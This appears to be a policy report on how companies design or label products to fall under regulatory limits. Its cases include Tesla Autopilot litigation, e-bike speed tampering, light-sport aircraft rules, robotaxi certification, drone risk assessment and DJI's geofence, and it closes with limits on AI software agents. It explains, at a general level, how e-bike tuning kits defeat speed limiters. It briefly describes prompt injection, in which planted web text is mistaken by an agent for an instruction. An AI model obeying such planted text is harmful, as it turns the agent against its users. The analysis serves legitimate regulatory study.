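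A Florida jury divided the responsibility for one such crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him. A road with an intersection like this was outside the domain stated for Autopilot in Tesla's manual.

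In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). It awarded $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Insurance Journal reports that the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it.

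Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishment has no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cut would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million.

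The Chamber argues that the law should not require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. This objection matters most for limits on where a system works. If the court agrees, a company that names suitable roads in its manual will have less reason to make the car restrict the system to those roads.

Tesla has settled other cases before trial, including, in September 2026, the one over the Interstate 680 crash. ITHome reports that the judge in that case had ruled in May 2025 that the name "Autopilot" was itself misleading and had let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation go ahead. NHTSA had similarly criticized the name for suggesting that the driver is not in control. A manual's instruction to pay constant attention has less effect if the product's name suggests otherwise.

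## Products designed or labelled to fall under a limit

When products below a limit are regulated more lightly, companies have a reason to build right up to that limit. This is often lawful and intended. NHTSA, for example, created the 25 mph vehicle class so that firms could sell 25 mph vehicles. But owners can alter a product after they buy it, and a company can claim a more lightly regulated class when the regulator doubts that its product belongs there. Inspectors can catch a new product that breaks a limit by measuring it. To find altered products, they have to test the ones in use, and a dispute over what a category means may need a legal ruling as well as a test.

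In France, many labour rules start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including a duty to set up a works council. In a 2016 paper in the American Economic Review, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that firms cluster just below 50 employees and that the number of firms drops sharply at 50. The Institut des Politiques Publiques, a research institute in Paris, later compared the headcounts that firms declared with payroll records and concluded that many firms had under-reported their staff. A cluster below a threshold can therefore come from real changes or from misreporting, and a regulator needs a second source of data to tell which.

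A threshold can also make products more dangerous. Japan's fuel economy targets for cars became easier in steps as weight increased. Koichiro Ito and James Sallee estimated that manufacturers had made about one model in ten heavier, by about 110 kg on average, to qualify for an easier target. Extra weight makes a car more dangerous to the people it hits.

### Electric bicycles

Laws on electric bicycles limit motor power and the speed at which the motor stops helping. A bike within these limits needs no registration or licence in most places, but one that exceeds them is legally a moped or motorcycle.

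| Class | Motor stops helping at | Throttle | Motor power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Class 1 | 20 mph | No | 750 W |
| US Class 2 | 20 mph | Yes | 750 W |
| US Class 3 | 28 mph | No | 750 W |
| EU electric bicycle | 25 km/h (15.5 mph) | No | 250 W |
| EU speed pedelec (treated as a moped) | 45 km/h (28 mph) | No | 4,000 W |

The US power limit does little to hold a bike to its speed limit. On a flat road with no wind, the power needed to hold a speed *v* is roughly

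$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho C_dA\,v^3 + C_r m g\,v$$

The first term is air resistance and the second is the rolling resistance of the tyres. With an upright rider, a total mass of 100 kg and typical drag values, holding 20 mph takes about 330 watts. A 750-watt motor could reach about 27 mph without pedalling. Only the bike's software keeps a 750-watt Class 2 bike at 20 mph, so changing a setting can remove the limit. The European limit of 250 watts leaves much less to spare, since 250 watts gives about 18 mph. But that limit applies to continuous power, and many motors can deliver far more in bursts.

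Some makers sell bikes with an "off-road" mode, which the rider can unlock from the display or a phone app. Tuning kits work on bikes without such a mode. Many motors measure speed by how often a magnet on the wheel passes a sensor. A kit placed between the sensor and the motor can forward only half the signals, so the motor keeps helping until the bike reaches twice its legal limit or runs out of power.

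There are few reliable counts of how many e-bikes exceed their class. Police mostly test bikes that look too fast, so the failure rate in their tests overstates the share of e-bikes that are illegal. Suppose a tenth of e-bikes are illegal, and police test half of those but only one in twenty of the legal ones. Slightly more than half of the tested bikes would then fail. Some riders also switch back to the legal mode before an officer tests the bike, which lowers the failure rate. Random roadside tests that cover every mode would give a better estimate.

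Measuring a bike's speed on the road is not enough to show tampering, because a rider can legally exceed the limit by pedalling hard or going downhill. Most riders also travel well below the limit. Katja Schleinitz and colleagues fitted instruments to people's own bikes in Germany and found average speeds of about 15 km/h on ordinary bicycles, 17 km/h on e-bikes and 23 km/h on speed pedelecs. The risk from tampering therefore depends on how often riders use the extra speed. A bike at 45 km/h has 3.2 times the kinetic energy it has at 25 km/h.

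Adrian Fernandez and colleagues estimated in JAMA Surgery that e-bike injuries treated in US emergency departments rose from about 750 in 2017 to about 23,500 in 2022. Much of that rise must come from the growth in e-bike riding. The injury records don't reliably show the bike's class or whether anyone had modified it, so they can't show whether bikes above the limit cause more injuries per mile than legal ones.

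To control this, California has required manufacturers since 2017 to attach a permanent label showing the bike's class, top assisted speed and motor wattage. An officer can read the label in seconds, but it doesn't show later modifications. Two laws in force since January 2025 address those. Under SB 1271, a vehicle does not count as an e-bike if its manufacturer intends it to be modifiable to exceed 20 mph on motor power alone or 750 watts. AB 1774 bans the sale of devices that take an e-bike outside its legal definition. Both laws put responsibility on companies, which are easier to inspect than thousands of riders. Proving what a manufacturer intended is harder than measuring speed, although a button in the company's own app that removes the limit is good evidence.

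Dutch police test suspect e-bikes on a portable roller bench, which shows the speed at which the motor stops helping. A bike that fails counts as an unapproved moped. Much of the Dutch concern is about fat bikes, e-bikes with thick tyres that are popular with teenagers. In 2025 the government decided against a separate legal class for them, partly because makers could escape it by changing a defining feature. They could narrow the tyres, for example, without making the bike any slower.

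### Weight and stall speed in light aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced a poor proxy for risk with a better one in its rules for light-sport aircraft. It created this class in 2004 for recreation and training, and let manufacturers declare that a design met industry standards instead of obtaining a full FAA type certificate. To qualify, an aeroplane could have at most two seats and weigh no more than 1,320 pounds at take-off, or 1,430 if it operated from water. Its stall speed, the lowest speed at which the wings can hold the aircraft up, could be no more than 45 knots.

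Weight is easy to check, and a light aircraft hits the ground with less energy than a heavy one at the same speed. But the easiest way to stay under a weight cap is to leave things out. Cessna's Skycatcher, a two-seat trainer built for this class, could carry about 490 pounds, including fuel. Full tanks took 144 pounds, which left about 345 for two people and their bags. A stronger cabin or a parachute for the whole aircraft would have left even less.

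The FAA dropped the weight cap in July 2025, in a rule called Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification, or MOSAIC. It concluded that the cap had kept manufacturers from adding sturdier structures and safety equipment. The new rule, which has applied to aircraft certification since July 2026, instead limits an aeroplane's stall speed to 61 knots in its landing configuration. It also allows up to four seats. The FAA expected the stall limit to restrict weight indirectly, since a heavier aircraft needs more lift. The relation is

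$$v_s = \sqrt{\frac{2W}{\rho\, S\, C_{L,\max}}}$$

where *W* is the aircraft's weight, *ρ* the density of the air, *S* the wing area and *C*<sub>L,max</sub> the most lift the wing can generate for its size and speed. A designer who needs a lower stall speed can cut weight, enlarge the wing or fit better flaps. All of these let the aircraft land more slowly.

Stall speed indicates the danger to occupants more directly than weight does, because a pilot whose engine fails usually has to touch down slightly above that speed. The energy each person's body must lose in the crash depends on that speed, not on the aircraft's weight. If two aircraft stall at the same speed, the heavier one may protect its occupants better because some of its extra weight can go into structure that absorbs the impact.

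The new limit is still looser than the old one. An aircraft at 61 knots has 1.8 times the energy per pound of one at 45 knots. The FAA expected the class to include aircraft of about 3,000 pounds, which at 61 knots have about four times the energy of a 1,320-pound aircraft at 45. The old limit applied with the flaps up, so the difference is somewhat larger than these figures show. In 2023 the FAA proposed a limit of 54 knots with the flaps up, then raised it after manufacturers and pilots commented. A regulator can adopt a better proxy and loosen the threshold at the same time, and it should judge the two changes separately.

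A low stall speed mainly limits the severity of a crash. It doesn't make an engine failure less likely or keep a pilot from losing control. The FAA can verify the stall speed with a flight test, but checking the design for other weaknesses still requires engineering evidence.

### The Level 2 label in California

A company can sometimes stay under a threshold by describing its product differently. California's DMV applies its permit rules for autonomous vehicles only to systems at Level 3 and above, because state law defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive without a human's active control or monitoring.

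SAE's levels depend on how the manufacturer intends people to use a feature, not on how well the feature drives. A system can therefore be classified before anyone has tested it, but the company's own description largely decides the class. EU law similarly exempts some AI systems intended for narrow tasks.

In December 2016, Uber started carrying passengers in self-driving test cars in San Francisco without a permit. It said the cars did not meet California's definition of an autonomous vehicle because an employee monitored each one. The DMV disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian there while the employee assigned to monitor it was watching a video.

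Tesla made a similar argument with more success. It told the DMV that the city-street version of its Full Self-Driving software was a Level 2 system, because the driver had to supervise it and respond to its errors. The DMV accepted this at first, but in January 2022 it told Tesla that it was reconsidering because it had seen videos of dangerous driving. The DMV never moved the system into the permit programme. Instead it brought a case about Tesla's advertising, and in December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were deceptive. Tesla changed its marketing and avoided a suspension of its licences.

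Under the DMV's position, a company that tests a Level 4 prototype with a trained employee at the wheel needs a permit and must report collisions to the state, yet a manufacturer needs no permit for an untrained customer to supervise a Level 2 system on the same street. Drivers who supervise these systems do catch many errors, and NHTSA separately requires companies to report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems. But the crashes involving Autopilot show that a manufacturer can't assume drivers will pay attention.

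The label also becomes less informative as the software improves. A driver who covers 30 miles a day with a system that makes a dangerous error every 100 miles has to correct it about twice a week. If the errors come every 1,000 miles, the driver corrects one about once a month and has more reason to trust the car between errors. A regulator looking from outside can see only that somebody is in the driver's seat, and to judge the risk would have to test how often drivers need to intervene, how much time they have, and how often they succeed.

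### Zoox's exemption

Manufacturers certify their own vehicles under federal rules, and this has led to a sharper dispute over classification. In July 2022 Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, announced that it had certified a vehicle with no driving controls as meeting every applicable standard. NHTSA investigated, inspected two of the vehicles, and reported "multiple apparent noncompliances" in December 2024. NHTSA's *Certification* (2025), the summary that closed the investigation, calls Zoox an outlier for certifying such a vehicle instead of seeking an exemption.

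Zoox still defended its position in March 2025. In a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), it said its recent discussions with NHTSA concerned mirrors, windshield wipers, a defroster and a foot-operated brake pedal, none of which its software needed. Three months later it applied for an exemption to demonstrate the vehicles. NHTSA granted the exemption in August 2025, and one condition was that Zoox remove or cover every statement that the vehicles met all the standards. By then, three years had passed since the announcement, and the investigation covered only 64 vehicles.

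Zoox needed a second exemption to run a commercial service. NHTSA (2026) invited public comment on the application in March. NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption for two years from 31 July 2026. It covers parts of eight standards, including those for brakes, rear visibility and crash protection, and Zoox may build up to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA also attached operational authorizations, which it can widen later.

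To grant the exemption, NHTSA had to find that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met every standard, which is not the same as finding that the software drives well. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the agency as writing that there were "no performance requirements" for a system that replaces a human driver, and that it could not use an exemption decision to demand better performance. As with Nuro's delivery vehicle, NHTSA gained its extra oversight because the vehicle lacked ordinary equipment, not because software was driving it.

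### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla chose the route that Zoox had abandoned. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day with *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and describes them as lacking permanently attached manual controls, such as a brake pedal, steering wheel and mirrors. Tesla had told the agency that the vehicles met all applicable standards and that it planned to add more vehicles and cities.

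The classification has large commercial consequences. *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (Axios, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wants to produce Cybercabs by the millions. If the car complies with federal safety standards, as Tesla maintains, the company needs no exemption and faces no federal cap on production. With an exemption, it could build only 2,500 a year.

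One week after the launch, NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath. Most standards assume a human driver, and Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects Tesla to argue that some therefore don't apply to a car without one. That argument is hard to make for the brake standard, which requires that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". NHTSA told Tesla that a manufacturer cannot certify that a car without a foot control complies with this provision.

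NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had used temporary controls, according to CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026). A company could in principle attach a pedal and a steering wheel to certify a car, then remove them before carrying passengers. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain how removing such controls would comply with the ban on disabling safety equipment. Nothing published so far shows that Tesla did this. The agency also demanded any information suggesting that the cars fail a standard, including results from tests that Tesla considered invalid.

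Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) quotes the only sentence in the public version of the company's reply: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." Rival companies, researchers and passengers therefore can't read the reasoning Tesla gave NHTSA. By contrast, Zoox's exemption file includes public versions of its application, owner's manual and emergency response guide.

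The fines for not answering are modest for a company of Tesla's size. NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) gives a maximum of $27,874 a day, or about $10 million a year, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Falsifying or withholding information can lead to prison, which is probably a stronger reason to answer truthfully.

It is easy to see that a Cybercab has no brake pedal. Whether the law requires one is a separate question from whether the car can stop safely. A track test could measure its stopping distance when the software commands the brakes, but learning whether the software brakes at the right time would take much more testing. The missing controls could also matter in an emergency, because passengers have no manual way to take over, as Condon (2026) notes in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs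 a day after launch*.

A rule change may remove the legal question before NHTSA answers it. *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* (Popa, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving. When NHTSA announced the Cybercab inquiry, it said that it was working on eight such changes and that the existing standards remained in force until it finished. There is good reason to drop the requirement, since a pedal is of little use in a car with no driver. But if NHTSA does so, a Cybercab that had needed an exemption could comply without any change to its brakes or software.

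The exemption process currently caps production, provides for public comment and gives NHTSA continuing control over where a vehicle operates. Once a car without a pedal can meet the ordinary standards, its maker will no longer need to accept those conditions. NHTSA is working with a consortium linked to SAE on performance standards for automated driving, and that work could take three years. If the equipment rules change first, companies could expand their fleets for years before NHTSA has a federal test of how well the software drives.

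## Drones: oversight scaled to place and containment

When a small drone fails, it mostly endangers the people underneath it, so its risk depends heavily on where it flies. European rules therefore require operators to work out who is below the drone and who is nearby for all but the simplest flights, and how much evidence the authority wants depends on the answers.

### European and American drone rules

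The EU sorts drone flights into three categories. The open category is for low-risk flights, which need no advance approval. Roughly, the drone must weigh less than 25 kg and stay within the pilot's sight, no higher than 120 metres and away from crowds. Riskier flights fall into the specific category, where the operator generally needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The certified category covers flights comparable to crewed aviation, such as those carrying passengers, and authorities certify the aircraft much as they would an aeroplane.

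US rules still depend mostly on keeping the drone in sight. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the FAA finalised Part 107 in 2016 for drones of up to 55 pounds and amended it in 2021 to allow some flights over people. A company that wants to fly beyond the pilot's view needs a waiver. In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108 to make such flights routine, and CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that operators would no longer need case-by-case waivers. The proposal has two tiers. SkyTrade's guide for drone operators describes the first as a faster, more limited permit, and Pilot Institute's guide describes the second as a certificate linked to population density.

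The drone news site DroneXL (2026) reports that the FAA missed a deadline of 1 February 2026 for Part 108, which President Trump had set by executive order. The FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July, and Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that the text was not yet public. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the deadline in federal law.

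The proposal's most disputed provision would sometimes require a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position electronically to yield to a Part 108 drone. This would not apply near airports and heliports, in the busier classes of controlled airspace or above the most densely populated areas. The last exception bases a rule about air traffic on the number of people on the ground. Population density is a good guide to how many people falling wreckage might hit, but a thinly populated valley can still be busy with crop dusters and rescue helicopters. The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026, and the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

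### How SORA scores a flight

The main method for assessing drone risk in the EU's specific category is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), written by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The EU's aviation safety agency accepts SORA as one way to comply with the EU's rule on risk assessment (EASA, 2023).

The current version, JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), sets a target of less than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is less than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly avoid each other by sight, and less than one per billion where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart. According to the UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, JARUS chose these values so that drones would be no more dangerous to bystanders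 than crewed aircraft.

In the first of SORA's ten steps, the operator describes the flight and draws its boundaries. The drone normally stays inside a "flight geography". If it strays into the surrounding contingency volume, the crew must bring it back. If it escapes that volume, it should come down within the ground risk buffer beyond. The margins must allow for delays and for errors in navigation and maps. A drone flying at 30 m/s covers another 30 metres for every second its software or pilot takes to react.

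Step 2 gives the flight an intrinsic ground risk class, based on the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density in the area and its buffer. These are the classes for the three smaller sizes of drone:

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled ground, no bystanders | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
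| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

A delivery drone 2.5 metres across, with a top speed of 30 m/s (67 mph), is in class 4 when it flies above farmland with just under 50 people per square kilometre.

The table is a logarithmic scale. EASA's *Guidelines for the calculation of the critical area of Unmanned Aircrafts* (2023) gives each size of drone a critical area, the patch of ground where a crash could hit someone. It is 8 square metres for the smallest size and grows tenfold with each larger one. The population bands also grow tenfold. If *A* is the critical area in square metres and *D* the upper limit of the population band, the class is

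$$\text{ground risk class} \approx \log_{10}(A \times D) + 0.4$$

Each step up in class therefore means about ten times as many people in the path of a crash. For the delivery drone, *A* is 80 square metres, so on average 0.004 people would be in the path of a crash.

This step uses the maximum speed the drone's designer allows. An operator can't get a lower class just by promising to fly slowly, partly because flying slower doesn't necessarily shrink the area a crash would hit.

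In step 3, the operator can lower the class with mitigations such as roofs that protect people indoors, observers on the ground, and parachutes. Each 90% reduction in risk lowers it by about one class. Restrictions on place or time, such as flying when few people are outside, can lower it by one or two classes, but only with a medium or high standard of proof, which the operator's own declaration does not meet. If most people near the delivery route are indoors and the drone is too light to break through a roof, its class falls from 4 to 3.

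Steps 4 to 6 cover encounters with crewed aircraft. The airspace gets a letter, from *a*, where a drone will almost never meet a crewed aircraft, to *d*, where it often could. An operator can argue for a letter closer to *a*, for instance by avoiding busy hours, and must then have a way to avoid the remaining traffic. Suppose the delivery drone flies in class *b*, where encounters are unlikely but not negligible. Below 500 feet, a drone avoids crewed aircraft mostly by descending quickly to a height where they don't fly.

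Step 7 combines the two scores into an assurance level from I to VI. Ground class 3 and air class *b* give level II. The more demanding score usually determines the level, so the same drone in air class *c* would need at least level IV, even over uninhabited land.

The level then determines how much the operator must prove about 17 safety objectives, such as maintenance, crew training and recovery from human error (step 9). Usually, the operator declares that it meets an objective at the low standard of robustness, supplies evidence at the medium standard, and has a competent third party check at the high standard. The table shows how many objectives fall under each standard.

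| Assurance level | No proof required | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| II | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| III | 1 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| IV | 0 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| VI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

At level II, the delivery company can simply declare that it meets most of the requirements. It doesn't have to prove that a competent manufacturer built the drone. In step 10, it puts its claims and evidence in one file for the authority.

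### Containment and the people next door

The delivery drone gets this light treatment because it flies over farmland, so it has to stay there. Step 8 sets how strong the evidence that it will stay there must be, depending on who is outside that area.

The adjacent area extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. For the delivery drone that is 5.4 km. The operator estimates the average population density there and checks for large outdoor crowds within 1 km of the approved volume. In the table below, only the surroundings change, while the drone, its route and the people underneath stay the same. The last two columns show the containment requirement if the operator met a higher assurance level.

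| Adjacent area | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suburbs, 3,000 people per km², no large crowd | Low | Low | Low |
| City, 20,000 people per km², no large crowd | Medium | Low | Low |
| The same city, with 60,000 people at an outdoor event within 1 km | High | Medium | Low |
| The same city, with 500,000 people at an outdoor event within 1 km | Out of scope | Out of scope | Medium |

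So the level II delivery drone can fly beside the suburbs with low containment, but it can't fly in the specific category at all beside the crowd of half a million people.

A crash on the farmland has an average of 0.004 people in its path, and if roofs protect nine in ten of them, it kills an average of 0.0004. A crash in the city kills 0.16 on average, or 400 times as many. This ratio is *k* in the domain-exit formula. If one loss of control in 400 carried the drone into the city, the expected deaths there would equal those on the farmland.

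Reading across a row shows how SORA lets an operator trade containment against dependability. Beside the event with 60,000 people, the operator can keep the drone at level II and meet the high standard for containment. Alternatively, it can meet level IV, which requires at least medium robustness for 16 of the 17 objectives, and then meet only the low standard for containment, because a more dependable drone gets out of control less often. US rules for low-speed vehicles have no such adjustment, even where a state opens faster roads to these vehicles.

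Containment can also affect the earlier steps. A higher containment standard may require a wider buffer, and if that buffer includes a village, the operator has to recalculate the ground risk class.

Using average population density is a weakness because it can hide a town. A compact town of 20,000 people in the middle of farmland raises the average over a 5.4 km radius to only about 270 people per square kilometre, which counts as nearly empty. JARUS uses the average because a runaway drone could head in any direction, but if the wind usually blows towards the town, the average understates the danger. Operators can also lower the average by extending the approved volume across empty fields, which pushes the edge of the adjacent area farther into the countryside. JARUS tells authorities to watch for applicants who add land they don't intend to use.

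Any electronic boundary also depends on accurate position data. Buildings can block or reflect satellite signals, radio interference can drown them out, and a map can put a boundary in the wrong place. If the autopilot and the boundary check share one faulty position, the drone can cross the line while its software shows it inside. Tracking the drone by other means might catch that error, which a second copy of the map would not, but the crew would also need a separate way to end the flight.

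### DJI's geofence

Most hobby flights fall in the open category and never go through SORA. For many of them, the main electronic boundary was one a manufacturer had added voluntarily. DJI has about 70% of the global drone market, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *Drone company's software will no longer stop flights over wildfires*.

DJI introduced its geofence in 2013, when few countries had detailed drone rules. The drone compared its satellite position with a map of restricted zones, such as airports and prisons, and would not take off in them or fly into them. A pilot with permission to fly in a zone could apply to DJI to unlock it. Videomaker's *DJI removes geofencing No Fly Zones* reports that the system also recognised temporary restrictions, including those over wildfires.

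DJI then replaced the blocks with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. It began in January 2024 with the UK and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France, and added Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June. DJI (2025) announced the same change for the remaining EU countries and for the United States, where it took effect on 13 January 2025.

The company had practical reasons. A US pilot could get instant approval from the FAA's automated system to fly near an airport, but then had to wait while DJI staff reviewed a separate request. That delay was worst for police and fire crews on urgent work. DJI had also based its airport zones on an international standard that didn't always match the FAA's maps, so pilots were unsure where they could fly.

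DJI also argued that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and that in more than ten years none had chosen to require geofencing. The FAA confirmed to NBC 7 San Diego that it has no such requirement. DJI added that the European change had brought "no evidence of increased risk", but it cited no figures. That lack of evidence is not very reassuring without a study, such as one comparing airspace violations in Germany and France during 2024 with those in countries that still had the blocks. Researchers could make this comparison because countries switched at different times.

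### The collision over Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, four days before the US change, Peter Akemann launched a DJI drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at damage from the Palisades Fire, according to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025). He flew it at least 2.5 km towards the fire and lost sight of it. The drone hit a Super Scooper, a plane that drops water on fires, and left a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in its wing. The FAA had banned drones from the area.

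The two crew members landed safely, but officials stopped all firefighting flights for 30 minutes, and the plane was out of service for four days. Repairs cost at least $65,169. Akemann pleaded guilty and received 14 days in prison, 30 days of home detention, and about $156,000 in restitution and fines, according to ABC7's *Culver City man who crashed drone into Super Scooper gets 2 weeks* (2025).

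The drone was a DJI Mini 3 Pro, according to PetaPixel's *Drone Pilot Who Flew Into Firefighting Airplane Attempts to Avoid Prison* (2025). That model weighs just under 250 g with its standard battery. SORA puts drones this light and slow in the lowest ground risk class, however many people are below, and requires only low containment for them. That is sensible for people on the ground, but the drone's light weight did not protect the firefighting plane it hit, which was flying low and fast.

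Akemann's lawyers said he had relied on DJI's geofence and that it failed. No public investigation has tested this claim. The NTSB left the case to the FBI, determined no cause and plans no report, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Canadair CL-415 C-GQBE, Thursday 9 January 2025* (2025). So it isn't known whether the geofence was switched on, whether it had received the fire restriction, or whether it malfunctioned.

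### Incursions before and after the change

No published count can show how DJI's change affected flights over wildfires. The longest series comes from the US Forest Service. The table combines figures for earlier years from *Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026) with the 2026 count reported by DroneXL (2026).

| Period | Drone incursions over wildfires |
| --- | --- |
| 2018–2024 | 125, or about 18 a year |
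| 2025, Palisades and Eaton fires | 184 |
| 2025, all other fires | 34 |
| 2026, to late August | 67 |

Outside Los Angeles, incursions nearly doubled in 2025 and rose again in 2026, as one would expect if the blocks had been working. But the largest surge came while the blocks were still in place. NBC 7 San Diego counted 168 incursions over the two Los Angeles fires before 13 January.

The annual totals also depend heavily on individual fires. A sheriff in Washington state reported 26 incursions on 2 August 2026. If the national count includes them, that one day accounts for more than a third of the 2026 total.

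Detection has changed too. After the Los Angeles collision, the FBI and local agencies used equipment that can locate a drone and its pilot as soon as the drone powers on, and made 49 detections and intercepts in one day. More of this equipment would raise the count even if pilots behaved as before. The Forest Service suspects its figures are too low.

Agencies also disagree on the totals. For 2025, the Interior Department (2026) recorded 53 incursions, while the Forest Service recorded 218. The Office of Rep. Bynum's *Wildfire Aerial Response Safety Act One-Pager* (2025) reports that the National Interagency Fire Center had counted at least 34 by mid-September, a count too low to include most of the incursions in Los Angeles. For earlier years, SAN's *Drones forced firefighting aircraft to stop efforts 10 times in 2024* (2024) gives an average of 23 a year rather than 18.

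None of these counts shows which drones were DJI's or which software they ran. The software version matters because US pilots had to install the update themselves, so some drones would have kept the old blocks after January 2025. A useful study would need the model and software version of each drone investigators traced, and some estimate of how many people were flying near fires.

### The pilot's duty and built-in limits

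Adam Welsh, DJI's head of public policy, told NBC 7 San Diego that people with bad intent would have disabled the geofence anyway. Some pilots look for ways around such limits. AFOSI's *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted launch* reports that a man convicted of flying over Vandenberg Space Force Base in California had exchanged messages about software hacks to bypass altitude limits.

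But many pilots who fly drones near fires have no bad intent. The Forest Service sorts pilots who do this into criminal, careless and clueless, and a block can stop a careless or clueless pilot who would dismiss a warning. Akemann may have been careless or clueless, since NBC Los Angeles reports that the authorities found no evidence that he meant to hit the plane. Tesla's experience with Autopilot also suggests that people will use a system in places where its instructions tell them not to.

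Punishing the drone pilot may deter others, and in this case it will help pay for the repairs. But the sentence came eight months after the fire, too late to help the firefighters who needed the plane that week.

The best argument against blocks is that they can stop a flight that ought to happen, such as a search for a missing person. But DJI's complaints were mostly about slow unlocking and inaccurate maps. Adopting the FAA's map fixed the inaccuracies and didn't require removing the blocks. A drone that unlocked when it received the FAA's electronic approval would avoid much of the delay.

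Wildfires are an easier case than airports because hardly any private pilots have permission to fly over a fire, so a block would seldom stop a lawful flight. Fire crews would need a reliable way to override the block, since the Forest Service now uses many more of its own drones. The block would also depend on live data. Fire agencies have to send each restriction to the FAA, and the pilot's app has to download it, perhaps where the fire has cut off the phone network. Like Waymo's weather alerts, the block would have no effect in the minutes before the restriction arrived.

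DJI could remove its geofencing blocks with a software update because no US rule required them. A regulator that wanted to relax other drone rules because drones have a geofence would have to require every manufacturer to include it and test that it works, as SORA already does for the riskier containment cases.

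## Software agents: limits on tools, access and purpose

Software agents are programs, now usually built on a language model, that plan a task and carry it out in several steps with tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. Companies can limit which tools an agent uses, which data and networks it reaches, how much it spends and which tasks it takes on. These limits take the place of the speed and location limits used for physical machines.

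### Limits that replace speed and place

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is what the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how much it decides for itself, which depends on its instructions and on how often a person has to approve a step. Most of the limits in this table restrict the action-space.

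| Limit on the agent | Closest vehicle limit | How it lowers risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which data it can read | Keeping off busy streets | Exposes fewer people |
| Which networks it can reach | Geofence | Exposes fewer outside systems |
| Which tasks it may do | Motorways only | Reduces the variety of situations |
| Which tools it can call | Fixed route | Reduces the variety of actions and can exclude the most harmful |
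| Read-only access | Speed cap | Reduces the harm from each failure |
| Spending cap | Speed cap | Reduces the harm from each failure |

A network limit keeps an agent away from systems it might damage and, unlike a geofence, also keeps outsiders away from the agent. In an attack called prompt injection, someone can plant text on a web page that an agent mistakes for an instruction. IMDA therefore counts access to external systems twice, as making a failure more likely and as making it worse.

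Read-only access offers less protection than it appears to, because an agent that can't change or delete a customer database can still reveal a customer's records to the wrong person, and nobody can undo the disclosure.

The number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of its risk. Some agents have only one tool, control of a computer's mouse and keyboard, but IMDA points out that such an agent can do anything a person could do with that computer and its browser.

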